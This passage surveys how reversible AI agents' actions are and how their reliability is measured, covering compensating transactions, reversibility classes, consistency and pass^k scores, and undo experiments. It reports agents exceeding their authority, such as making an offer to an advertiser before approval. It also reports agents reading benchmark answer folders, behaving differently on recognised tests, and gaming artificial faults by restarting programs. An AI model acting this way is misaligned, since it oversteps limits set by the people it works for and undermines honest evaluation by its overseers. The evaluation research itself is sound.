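Database researchers faced a different problem in the 1980s. A transaction is a group of changes that a database carries out completely or not at all. A long one can hold on to resources that other users need. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting it into a sequence of shorter transactions $T_1,\dots,T_n$, which they called a saga. Other users' transactions can run in between, so the database can no longer simply discard a half-finished saga. Instead, each step that may need undoing has a compensating transaction $C_i$. If the saga fails after step $j$, the database runs

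$$T_1,\dots,T_j,\;C_j,\dots,C_1$$

The system guarantees that either every step succeeds or the compensating transactions make up for the part that ran.

Suppose the agent merges the two Maria Lopez accounts and moves the daughter's store credit to her mother's account. The mother then spends some of it on an order. If the operator restores the earlier state exactly, the order disappears. A compensating transaction could instead give the daughter a new account with the full credit and charge the difference to the retailer, leaving the order in place. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990) explicitly aims to preserve the effects of later transactions that depend on the mistaken one. It guarantees only that the database ends in a consistent state, which may differ from the state that would have existed without the mistake.

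Compensation can therefore be better than exact restoration when other people have built on the agent's work. But a consistent result can still be unacceptable. A database might count as consistent if every order belongs to a customer and every balance adds up, even if the daughter has lost ten years of order history. Someone still has to decide what she and the retailer would accept.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) scores inverses and compensating actions on one scale. A person assigns each undo step a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 for their confidence in it. An exact inverse scores $w$, and a compensating action scores $w(1-w_{\text{loss}})$, where $w_{\text{loss}}$ represents a loss such as a cancellation fee. Actions with irreversible or external effects score 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so a single payment to an outsider makes the whole sequence score 0. However,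 a sequence of 4,000 steps that each score 0.999 also scores 0.999. If the weights were probabilities of success, that score would badly overstate the chance of undoing every step.

### Four classes and a ratio

Zhai and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a classification for AI agents. They designed it for users who change their instructions while an agent is working, so "acceptable" here means acceptable under the new instructions.

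| Class | Meaning | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (I) | The action does not change the world state | Reading a file, querying a database, fetching a web page |
| Reversible (R) | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a file, setting a flag |
| Compensable (K) | It has no exact inverse, but a further action leaves the world in an acceptable state | Sending an email and then a correction, cancelling a booked ticket for a fee |
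| Irreversible (X) | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | A settled payment, deleting unique data without a backup |

The formal condition for the idempotent class doesn't match its meaning. An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once:

$$\text{exec}(a)\circ\text{exec}(a)\equiv\text{exec}(a)$$

Every action that changes nothing satisfies this formula, but so do many actions that change a great deal. Once an agent has deleted a customer's record, a second request to delete it has no further effect, so the formula puts the deletion in the class that never needs undoing. Setting a flag is also idempotent, although Zhai and colleagues list it as reversible. The condition they need is $\text{exec}(a)\equiv\text{id}$. Idempotence is instead useful for determining whether an agent that loses its connection can safely repeat a request.

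The paper's main result, the Irreversibility Cost Principle, gives the cost of changing course after an action that conflicts with the new instructions. The cost is zero if the action is idempotent, the cost of performing its inverse if it is reversible, and some positive amount that no algorithm can avoid if it is compensable. After an irreversible action, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new instructions.

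Zhai and colleagues say in their proof that each case follows directly from the definitions, so the principle can't be used to work out how often agents take irreversible actions or what their mistakes cost. The principle is also slightly stronger than the definitions allow, because the irreversible class includes actions whose compensation exists but is too expensive. For those actions, carrying out the new instructions is possible but unaffordable. Zhai and colleagues conclude that only changes to the tools or the workflow, such as adding a way to cancel, can reduce these costs. That is true once the agent has acted, but before then a better model might ask which of two people called Maria Lopez the operator meant.

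Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio for a task $T$:

$$\rho(T)=\frac{\text{number of available tools in class I or R}}{\text{number of available tools}}$$

They derive a corollary from this, that in a run of $n$ actions, the expected number that are compensable or irreversible is at least $(1-\rho(T))\,n$. But the ratio counts the tools available to the agent, regardless of how often it calls each one. Suppose the agent has one tool each for searching, hiding rows, sending email and permanently deleting rows, so the ratio is 0.5. If it searches 19 times and hides one row, none of its 20 actions is compensable or irreversible, but the corollary predicts at least ten. The formula would hold if the agent were equally likely to pick each tool for every action.

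A run from Zhai and colleagues' own benchmark shows the same gap. With a ratio of 0.25, the agent took eight harmless or reversible steps and then one compensable step, where the corollary predicts an average of at least 6.75 out of nine. The ratio also changes if a developer adds tools that the agent never uses. Ten more read-only tools would raise the ratio in our example from 0.5 to 0.86 without making any deletion easier to undo. If an agent's only tool runs arbitrary database commands, that tool can perform actions in all four classes.

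The quantity that matters is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} P\big(\text{class}(a_t)\in\{K,X\}\big)$$

and to calculate it, the operator has to predict which actions the agent will choose. A list of tools gives the worst that could happen, and forecasting what the agent will probably do requires the methods of the previous section.

### Five classes and three conditions

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, pay more attention to who is doing the undoing. They classify a call by what happens if it succeeds as requested, in a stated environment and for a stated "principal", meaning the actor whose permissions and recovery tools are in question. An action counts as exactly restorable only under three conditions:

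- A version history or a copy made beforehand contains the complete earlier state.
- The principal can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

| Class | Criterion | Example from the customer database |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the agent, within a stated boundary | Searching for shared names |
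| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Editing an internal note after saving the old text |
| R2, compensable | There is a known follow-up step that leads to an acceptable substitute for the earlier state, and its cost is limited and can be worked out beforehand | Merging two internal records that staff can separate under a new number |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; the class also covers changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Deleting rows that only an administrator can restore |
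| R4, irreversible | The action discloses information, destroys something beyond recovery or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Deleting rows without a backup |

If a call has several effects, the most serious one determines its class. A call the system doesn't recognise is R4 until someone supplies better information.

The same deletion can fall into different classes depending on the set-up. If the agent saved the rows first and can restore them itself, and nobody outside has noticed, the deletion may be R1. If only the database administrator can restore them, it is R3. Zhai and colleagues require an inverse to exist but don't specify who must be able to perform it.

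Hiding a genuine customer's record is also less reversible here than under the simpler definitions. The operator can clear the flag, but if the customer has already tried to log in, an outsider has acted on the change. The action is probably R3 because it blocks her access. Zhai and colleagues would call it reversible.

These classes leave a lot of room for judgement. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed 150 of them with help from an AI system. Of the 148 rated tools, 75 kept their original class, 67 moved to a higher one and six to a lower one. Agreement was lowest for R1, where Sufi confirmed only one of 31 labels and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. The AI system proposed most of the ratings and Sufi approved them in batches, so the review doesn't show which labels are correct. But some of the disagreements came from different assumptions about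 what outsiders might see and who could perform the recovery, which the three conditions were supposed to settle.

Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 mixes two ideas. An action can be classed as R3 because a person has to carry out the recovery, or because the action affects access or availability, even if it is easy to reverse. An operator who sees only the label "R3" can't tell which reason applies.

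### One email, two classes

Zhai and colleagues classify a sent email as compensable. *Task-State Governance* similarly counts a cancellation message after a mistaken notification as compensation. Waghmare and Sufi classify intentionally delivering content to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message afterwards.

The disagreement is partly about which state counts. A second email can give Maria Lopez the correct information, but no later email can restore the original state if that state includes what she has read.

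How much this matters depends on the message. If the agent mistakenly tells Maria that it has closed her account, an apology five minutes later probably repairs most of the harm, so calling the email irreversible seems too strict. But if it sends Maria her daughter's order history, the daughter may reasonably think that no correction makes up for that. Under Zhai and colleagues' definitions, this second email is irreversible, even though "sent email" is their standard example of a compensable action. A single label for an email tool will therefore be wrong for one of these messages.

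Waghmare and Sufi's rule avoids the more dangerous mistake, but it treats a harmless reminder like a leak of private data. It also leaves a gap when a database change triggers a notification as a side effect, because Waghmare and Sufi classify the call by how recoverable the database change is. If the agent writes to Maria itself, the action is R4, but if it edits her record and the retailer's software automatically sends her the same text, the action could get a lower class. They say the boundary between these cases needs clearer guidance.

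### What a definition has to specify

The claim "Hiding these rows is reversible" is too vague to check. The operator could check this version: "Until 6 p.m. on Friday, whoever is on duty can restore the saved visibility flag of every row the agent changed, in under ten minutes and without affecting later orders."

That claim covers only the flags. It can be true even if hundreds of customers failed to log in, so anyone who cares about those customers has to include website access in the state. Faber and colleagues have to make the same choice when they list their facts, because a change to anything not listed cannot affect the verdict.

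It also names the person who will do the restoring and the time they have. Some actions become irreversible just because time passes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rates a trade still within its cancellation window as partially reversible and a settled payment as irreversible. The limit of $K$ steps in the reinforcement learning definition is also a deadline. Krakovna and colleagues' discount factor makes reachability fall gradually instead. With $\gamma_r=0.99$, a state 100 steps away has a reachability of 0.37 even if the agent is certain to get there.

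A definition of reversibility also needs a separate limit on the resources used to undo an action. In *Intrinsic Robot Safety through Reversibility of Actions*, Gavšin (2011) builds on the principle "Don't Do Things You Can't Undo" and proposes simulating a robot's return to its earlier state to measure the resources it is predicted to need. The operator may accept spending ten minutes to restore one customer by hand, but restoring 4,000 customers at that rate would take almost 28 days of non-stop work.

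Finally, the claim requires keeping orders that customers place after the agent's action. The database as a whole will therefore not return to its earlier state, so the clean-up would be irreversible under a definition that requires every fact to be as it was.

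## Tests that repeat the same task

To measure how predictable an agent is, testers give it the same task several times, resetting the environment before each run. They then change something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the request, and run the task again. The retailer's agent might hide the same rows in all five runs, then hide different ones when the operator writes "merge repeats" instead of "remove duplicates".

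Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University presented a detailed version of this design at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They ran each task five times, with the temperature at 0 for models that have that setting. They also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, they gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout, or changed the format of the data without changing its content, so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM". For each kind of change, the robustness score is the success rate with the change divided by the success rate without it, capped at 1.

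They call agreement between repeated runs "consistency" and reserve "predictability" for three scores of the agent's confidence: calibration, discrimination and the Brier score. An agent that does the same thing every time can therefore score low on predictability if it misjudges how often it succeeds.

### Scoring the runs

Outcome consistency depends only on whether each run succeeded. If a share $\hat p$ of the runs on a task succeed, that task scores

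$$(2\hat p-1)^2$$

and the agent's overall score is the average over all tasks. A task with four successes in five runs scores $(2\times0.8-1)^2=0.36$, and one with three successes scores 0.04. A task that always fails still scores 1.

With only five runs, this score overstates the consistency of an erratic agent. If the agent's true success rate is 50%, its score would approach 0 over many runs, but five runs can't split evenly, and the average score is 0.2. For a true success rate of 80%, the average is 0.49 rather than 0.36. An early version of the formula understated consistency instead. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online dashboard of the results, it gave zero to every task with mixed outcomes, so four successes in five scored no higher than an even split. Four readers spotted the mistake, and the researchers corrected it for the final paper.

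Two further scores compare the actions in each pair of runs, and on both a score of 1 means a perfect match. The first compares how often each type of action occurs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 for frequencies with no overlap. The second uses edit distance, as Yagubyan did, so it depends on the order of the actions. Suppose one run searches for duplicates, checks their orders and hides a row, while another searches, hides the row and then checks the orders. The pair scores 1 on action types because both runs contain the same three, but only 0.33 on order because it takes two edits to turn one three-step list into the other.

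Resource consistency covers money, time and the number of calls. For each resource $r$, the researchers divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean, which gives the coefficient of variation $\text{CV}_r$, and then compute

$$C_{\text{res}}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\text{CV}_r\Big)$$

where $R$ is the set of resources. If every resource has a standard deviation of half its mean, the score is 0.61. The calculation uses only successful runs, because a failed run may be cheap just because the agent gave up early.

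### Scoring the agent's confidence

After each task, Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that its work is correct. To measure calibration, they sort the $N$ answers into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence $\bar c_b$ with its success rate $\bar y_b$:

$$P_{\text{cal}}=1-\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert\bar y_b-\bar c_b\rvert$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. As in the earlier example, an agent can get a perfect 1 just by stating its average success rate every time.

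Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident about the tasks it gets right. Across all pairs of one successful and one failed task, it is the share in which the agent was more confident about the success. Random confidence would give about 0.5. The third measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Rabanser and colleagues average it over all tasks and subtract the result from 1, so that higher is better. They use this score alone as the overall predictability score because it improves with both calibration and discrimination.

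### The chance of succeeding every time

An agent that always fails gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, so operators also need a measure of how reliably it succeeds. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and shop customers, introduced pass^k, the probability that $k$ runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. The older measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of the $k$ runs succeeds. Pass@k is useful when a programmer can test several attempts and keep one that works, but less so in customer service, where an agent usually gets one attempt at a request such as a refund.

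If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and its runs are independent, it succeeds eight times in a row with probability $0.8^8$, or about 0.17. Testers don't know the true rate, so from $n$ runs with $c$ successes they estimate

$$\text{pass}^k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain no failure. With four successes in five runs, four of the ten possible groups of three are clean, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.4. Pass@3 is 1, because any three of the five runs include a success.

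The average success rate isn't enough to work out pass^k for a whole benchmark. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its runs over 100 tasks. If it always solves 80 of the tasks and never solves the rest, pass^8 is 0.8, and the operator can give the other 20 to a person. If it solves every task 80% of the time, pass^8 is 0.17, and the operator has no specific set of failing tasks to give to a person. Real agents fall in between. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early result in which GPT-4o completed 61% of shop tasks on a single run and 25% on all eight runs. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, the eight-run figure would have been about 2%.

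### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The first was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code. The second was the airline part of *τ-bench*, where a run succeeds if the booking database ends in the right state. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

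Princeton's dashboard averages each agent's scores over the two benchmarks. The table gives the lowest and highest of the 15 averages for each measure.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (average success rate) | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Consistency of action types | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Consistency of action order | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Resource consistency | 0.68 | 0.81 |
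| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Brier-based predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1 at best, 0.81 at worst | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed wording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Overall reliability is the unweighted average of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores. The researchers score rule-breaking separately because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

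The main finding is that reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. It rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Part of this gap comes from how reliability is scored. The least accurate agent, which succeeds 16.7% of the time, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the other 14, because it fails consistently. When an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. Most agents also scored close to the maximum for handling tool faults and changed formats, so later models had little room to improve.

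Rabanser and colleagues consider a related objection, that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They reply that this holds only near perfect accuracy. They add that two equally accurate models can differ in consistency, since one may fail on the same tasks every time while the other fails on different ones. That is a good reason to measure consistency, but it doesn't make the two growth rates comparable. The trend in pass^k would be more informative for an agent that works unattended.

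The separate scores are more useful than the total. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination did not improve on GAIA, and in some of the newest models it worsened. The most accurate agent on the dashboard scored 0.54 for discrimination, barely better than chance. On the airline tasks, every model was overconfident, and for most of them, giving a person the cases where the model was least confident would have worked no better than choosing cases at random.

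Agents also chose similar types of action from run to run, but in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can do a task in more ways. Consistency may also differ between kinds of work. For example, Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other.

### Randomness, unclear requests and changing plans

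These scores measure how much an agent varies, but not why. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues tried to separate three causes of this variation. They used the OSWorld benchmark to study agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. One strong agent, built on GPT-5, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% in all ten.

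To test the effect of randomness, they set the temperature to 0 and used arithmetic that doesn't depend on batch size. Pass^3, the share of tasks a model completes in all three runs, rose from 0.125 to 0.180 for OpenCUA and from 0.152 to 0.205 for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 0.222 to 0.166 for a small Qwen model. None of the three became fully repeatable. OpenCUA, for example, still succeeded in 26% of single runs but completed only 18% of tasks all three times. A model that gives the same output for the same input can vary only if its input varies, so presumably the desktop differed between runs, for instance in how quickly a window opened. Even cosmetic changes to the desktop reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 0.612 to 0.557, though they had no significant effect on GPT-5 or Kimi 2.5.

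The researchers next tested whether unclear requests caused failures by rewriting each request to spell out what counted as success. Separately, they let agents retry the original task up to five times after a failure, with or without a simulated user explaining what had gone wrong. The table shows pass^3 in each case.

| Model | Original request | Clarified request | Retries without explanation | Retries with explanation |
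|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.454 | 0.576 | 0.557 | 0.632 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.612 | 0.673 | 0.668 | 0.706 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 0.357 | 0.382 | 0.496 | 0.634 |

For GPT-5, clarifying the request once helped slightly more than allowing five blind retries. But both the rewritten requests and the simulated user's explanations drew on the benchmark's grading program. An operator who says "remove the duplicates" has no such program to consult, and may not have thought about the two people called Maria Lopez. Retrying, even with an explanation, also fails if the first attempt did something irreversible, such as permanently deleting the wrong customer.

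Finally, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues varied the agent's plan. Reusing one plan, written before the agent had tried the task, gave little or no gain over ordinary random runs. Plans based on records of earlier successes and failures worked better for some models. Starting from the clarified requests, two rounds of such planning raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 0.576 to 0.651 and Kimi's from 0.382 to 0.424, while Claude's fell from 0.673 to 0.662.

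These numbers are not a fair basis for ranking the three causes, because the researchers tested repeatable arithmetic on small models and clearer requests on large ones. The results do show that removing randomness is not enough. They also fit Yagubyan's finding that agents vary more when requests are vague.

### Results for current models

In late 2026, there is still a large gap between the share of tasks agents solve at least once and the share they solve every time. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated day at work among colleagues played by another AI model. The 100 tasks are technically easy, but the agent has to know what it may decide, promise or share. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest reasoning setting, succeeded in 68.2% of runs. Over three runs, it solved 84% of tasks at least once and 50% all three times.

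In one task, the agent runs a television schedule and has to move an advertiser's show. It must not offer the advertiser a new slot until the sales manager agrees. The agent waited in one of three runs but made the offer too early in the other two. In one of those, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read it. In half of the 32 tasks that the agent solved only sometimes, it did something it was not allowed to do in at least one failed run. More reasoning may not fix this. Across nine models, a higher reasoning setting led to 30% fewer failures to do something required, but only 10% fewer failures to hold back.

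Models with similar success rates can differ greatly in consistency. At their highest settings, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 50% of single runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 47%. Astra solved 40 of the 100 tasks in every run and 21 in only some runs, while Opus solved 24 in every run and 47 in only some. Astra is better for unattended work, but Opus is better if someone can check each attempt and start again, since it solved more tasks at least once. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise finds consistency most informative when success rates are about equal.

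Some of the variation in these workdays comes from the simulated colleagues, whose words are mostly unscripted and can differ between runs. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development, so the percentages don't apply to office work in general.

Coding agents have the same problem on hard tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven models five times each on 100 programming tasks they had selected for difficulty. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs.

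An agent can solve a similar number of tasks each time it repeats a test without solving the same ones. In *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery in simulated worlds, GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 20 worlds three times with different random noise. It solved 11, 13 and 13 of them. It solved eight worlds every time, four never, and the other eight on some attempts but not others.

### What repeated runs leave out

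A low consistency score may reflect harmless variety. If one run searches for duplicates by name and then by email, and another searches in the reverse order, both find the same rows before hiding them. Their action order still scores 0.33, the same as in the earlier example where the agent hid a customer before checking her orders. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving these scores out when variety is useful, as in brainstorming. For a database agent, it would be better to compare the final states and check separately that certain steps came in the right order.

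Runs can also agree when the agent is wrong. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* found moderately similar actions across runs even on tasks that an agent never solved. Repeated passes can also mislead if the grader is unreliable. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined 84 passes on a benchmark of professional tasks. Only 19 met all four of its conditions: the benchmark's own grader reproduced the score, the agent had actually worked out its answer, it had made no false claims about its work, and the result held over five runs. Depending on the agent, between 18% and 46% of tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail when repeated.

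Using another AI model as the grader doesn't solve this. Barres and colleagues had five models grade whether an agent had handled its workday well, without giving them the checklist. Four of the five flagged fewer than half of the failed runs. Some described the unapproved offer to the advertiser and marked it correct.

Five runs will usually miss a rare error. If an agent deletes the wrong table once in every 100 runs, five runs have about a 5% chance of revealing it. Showing that an error rate is very low takes far more runs without an error than these studies did on any one task. A pass-or-fail score also counts a misspelled name the same as a deleted table.

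The confidence scores have a different limitation because Rabanser and colleagues ask for them after the task is over. Their prompt tells the agent to consider whether it ran into errors, which it could not have known at the start. The scores are useful for deciding which finished work to check, but they don't measure whether anyone could have foreseen a failure. A warning after a permanent deletion comes too late to prevent it. The researchers argue that asking the agent is the only practical method for ordinary users, who can't inspect the model's internal workings. But users could just as easily ask before the run to get a forecast.

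Agents may also recognise the test. When the Princeton group checked its GAIA set-up, it found that file paths contained the words "gaia-benchmark" and that the agent had access to a folder holding the answers. In many cases, agents went straight to a website that listed them. The researchers closed these routes before producing their final results. An agent that looks up the answer every time will seem perfectly consistent, and so will one that is careful only when it notices a benchmark's name. Repeating the test can't expose either behaviour, because the agent will recognise it each time.

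## Tests that try to undo an agent's actions

To test whether an agent's mistakes can be repaired, researchers record the relevant state, let an agent or a script act, attempt a recovery, and compare the recovered state with the record. Repeating a task only shows how often the agent gets it wrong. Between the mistake and the recovery, researchers should also make a legitimate change, such as updating a customer's address, and check that the recovery preserves it.

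Waghmare and Sufi, who proposed the classes R0 to R4, ran tests of this kind on files, code repositories, databases and web browsers. Scripts made all the changes, so the results apply to the recovery methods, not to how well an AI model uses them.

### Restoring a file that someone else has edited

In the file tests, a script saved a copy of a text file and made the agent's edit. In some cases it then made a second edit on behalf of a colleague. It then tried to undo only the agent's edit, using one of three methods. The crudest method always restored the saved copy. Another restored it only if the file hadn't changed since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to identify the agent's changes and reverse only those.

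| Colleague's later edit | Always restore the copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original file returns | Original file returns | Original file returns |
| In a different paragraph | Colleague's edit is lost | File stays as it is | Only the agent's edit disappears |
| On the same line | Colleague's edit is lost | File stays as it is | File stays as it is |

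Each result was the same for four versions of the file, which differed in character set and line endings. In a fourth scenario, the script couldn't save a copy beforehand, and the system withheld the agent's edit. The four scenarios produced 48 observations in total. Restoring the copy erased the colleague's work in all eight cases that included any. Leaving the file alone preserves the colleague's work, but the agent's mistake also stays until a person deals with it.

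The merge compares text and not meaning, so it can still leave a mistake behind. Suppose the agent wrongly changes the retailer's refund period from 30 days to 60, and a colleague then adds an example further down about a customer who returns a lamp on day 45. The merge would put back "30 days" and keep the example, which is now wrong. *Aegis OS* (2026), a system for coding agents, deals with the same problem in software, where one agent may rename a function while another adds a line that uses the old name. It merges the edits in a private copy and can run a check there, such as compiling the program, before it changes the real files. A refund policy can't be compiled, so it would need a different kind of check.

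### Undo commands that undo the wrong thing

Waghmare and Sufi called six existing tools for code repositories and databases in 16 scenarios, each with two versions of the test data. Repeating all 32 observations gave identical results, as expected from deterministic software.

Git is a program that stores versions of a project, called commits. The documented way to undo the agent's commit is a "soft reset", which moves the project's history back one step without changing the files. This worked for ordinary commits, but when the agent had committed in the middle of merging two lines of work, the reset restored the history and the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress. Without that record, Git would store the next commit as an ordinary one, with no link to the second line of work.

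The reset did worse when a colleague had committed after the agent. Going back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the history instead of the agent's, although the colleague's file was still on disk. When a guard first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest, it blocked the reset.

In the database program SQLite, the agent created a table and the script undid this by deleting the table. If someone had added a row in the meantime, that row was deleted too. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that checked only for this match would have recorded a perfect recovery. Here too, a guard prevented the loss by leaving the table in place.

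Undoing changes to existing data needed a different method. The tool committed each change before it returned, so SQLite's rollback command could not undo it. The method that worked was to save the old value and restore it only if the current value was still the one the agent had written. If the retailer's agent overwrites Maria Lopez's address by mistake, this method restores the old address and keeps changes to other customers' rows. If Maria has since entered a new address herself, the method leaves it in place.

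All of these scenarios used invented data, and Waghmare and Sufi chose them to test particular claims about recovery, so the results don't show how often an undo fails in practice. The later changes also came after the agent's action and before the recovery began. The tests therefore didn't cover a case that could arise on a busy system, where a colleague saves a file between the guard's check and the restore.

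### Getting back an unsent draft

An agent that operates a web browser can lose someone's work just by closing a tab. Waghmare and Sufi tested when such work can be recovered by typing drafts into five kinds of editor, closing the page and trying to restore the text. They ran 46 cases in Chromium, 46 in Firefox and 20 in Safari, and repeated every case once.

| Editor | Page opened again from its address, all browsers | Closed tab restored, Chromium and Firefox | Closed tab restored, Safari |
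|---|---|---|---|
| Text box that saves nothing | Empty | Full draft | Empty |
| Text box that saves to the tab's own storage | Empty | Full draft | Empty |
| Text box that saves every change on the computer | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| Text box that saved only the first edit | First edit | Full draft | First edit |
| Rich-text editor that saves nothing | Empty | Empty | Empty |

So closing a tab can be harmless or destroy the draft, depending on the editor, the browser and which command the user tries afterwards, and no single reversibility label for "close tab" can be right everywhere. Even saving every change wasn't always enough to recover the draft. When the researchers restarted Chromium or Firefox with a separate user profile, all the text boxes came back empty. They caution that the tests also controlled the browsers in different ways, so the table isn't a fair comparison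 of Safari with the others.

### When the user changes the request halfway

Users also need to undo an agent's actions when they change their minds, even if the agent made no mistake. Zhai and colleagues built the StreamBench benchmark to test this. An agent uses simulated tools to plan an event, arrange a trip or publish a report in 12 to 15 steps. After the agent's first action that has no exact inverse, the user asks for something that conflicts with it. For example, after the agent emails a proposal for an indoor dinner, the user says it should be an outdoor barbecue.

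The Revision Absorber method looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. It reverses or compensates for each step from that point on where it can, and removes those steps from the agent's context. The agent then continues with the new request. The main experiment compared seven methods over 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, and another copy of DeepSeek graded the results from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages for five of the methods.

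| Method | Quality | Earlier steps thrown away | Total steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knows the new request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 18.0 | 77,100 |
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 | 27.6 | 136,800 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 30.2 | 116,600 |
| Carry on with the new request, undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 28.2 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the new request | 1.99 | 0 | 22.9 | 110,000 |

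The Absorber threw away 14.6 times fewer steps than a full restart, at similar quality. In a slightly larger set of runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in quality ran from 0.27 points worse to 0.05 points better, so a small loss of quality is possible.

The Absorber mainly helps by disturbing the outside world less, with 0.78 reversals or compensations per run compared with 3.44 for the restarts. A guest at this event would rather get one correction than a string of cancellations and new invitations. The 14.6 does not represent a saving in resources, since the Absorber's runs were only about 9% shorter than the restarts and used 17% more tokens.

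The timing of the objections also favours the method, because the user always objects straight after the action in question, so there is usually one step to undo. In a separate test with a scripted stand-in for the model, Zhai and colleagues delayed the objection until every compensable and irreversible action had already happened. The Absorber then threw away 2.10 steps and the restart threw away 7.67, and all methods reached about the same quality.

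Results with other models were weaker. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the Absorber scored 2.07, compared with 2.48 for a full restart and 2.08 for ignoring the user. With GPT-4o-mini, the Absorber scored only 0.03 points higher than continuing without undoing anything. Undoing did not help when the user only added something to the request, since the earlier work was still good. It helped most when the user imposed a new restriction, such as a budget limit, where the Absorber scored 2.72 compared with 1.92 for continuing.

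The rule itself has a gap because its search for conflicts skips reversible actions. Suppose the retailer's agent has hidden 30 rows when the operator adds, "Don't hide anyone who ordered this year." Hiding is reversible, so the Absorber finds no conflict and undoes nothing. Any hidden customers who ordered this year stay hidden unless the agent goes back and checks. The rule can also undo too much, since it discards every step after the first conflict, including steps the new request doesn't affect. *REVISE* (2026) instead decides whether to undo each step individually and keeps later work if it can prove that doing so is safe.

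### Undoing a failed repair before trying again

Undo can also help an agent complete its task. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a group of AI agents that repair faults in cloud services, the networks of programs that run large websites. A repair can easily make an outage worse, so the system treats each attempt as a transaction of at most 20 commands. Before and after the attempt, it scores how bad things are:

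$$\mu(s)=w_1|A|+w_2|V|+w_3|L|$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of active alerts, $|V|$ the number of broken service guarantees and $|L|$ the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights $w$ are positive. If the score is no higher after the attempt than before, the system keeps the changes. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses them, starting with the latest, and the system tries another plan. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty update raises the score from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

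Chen and colleagues tested the value of undo by removing parts of their system. Using GPT-4o, the full system fixed nine of 13 faults in the AIOpsLab benchmark. It fixed three when it could retry without undoing failed attempts, and two when it had only one attempt. So retrying helped little unless the system first undid the failed attempt. This is the best evidence in this section that undo improves an agent's results, though it comes from 13 problems and a model far behind those of late 2026, which would presumably need fewer retries.

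On a second benchmark, ITBench, the system fixed nine of 18 faults, but this result is weaker evidence about real repairs. In eight of the problems, it exploited the fact that restarting the affected programs removed the artificial faults. A restart would not fix a wrong setting or a broken disk.

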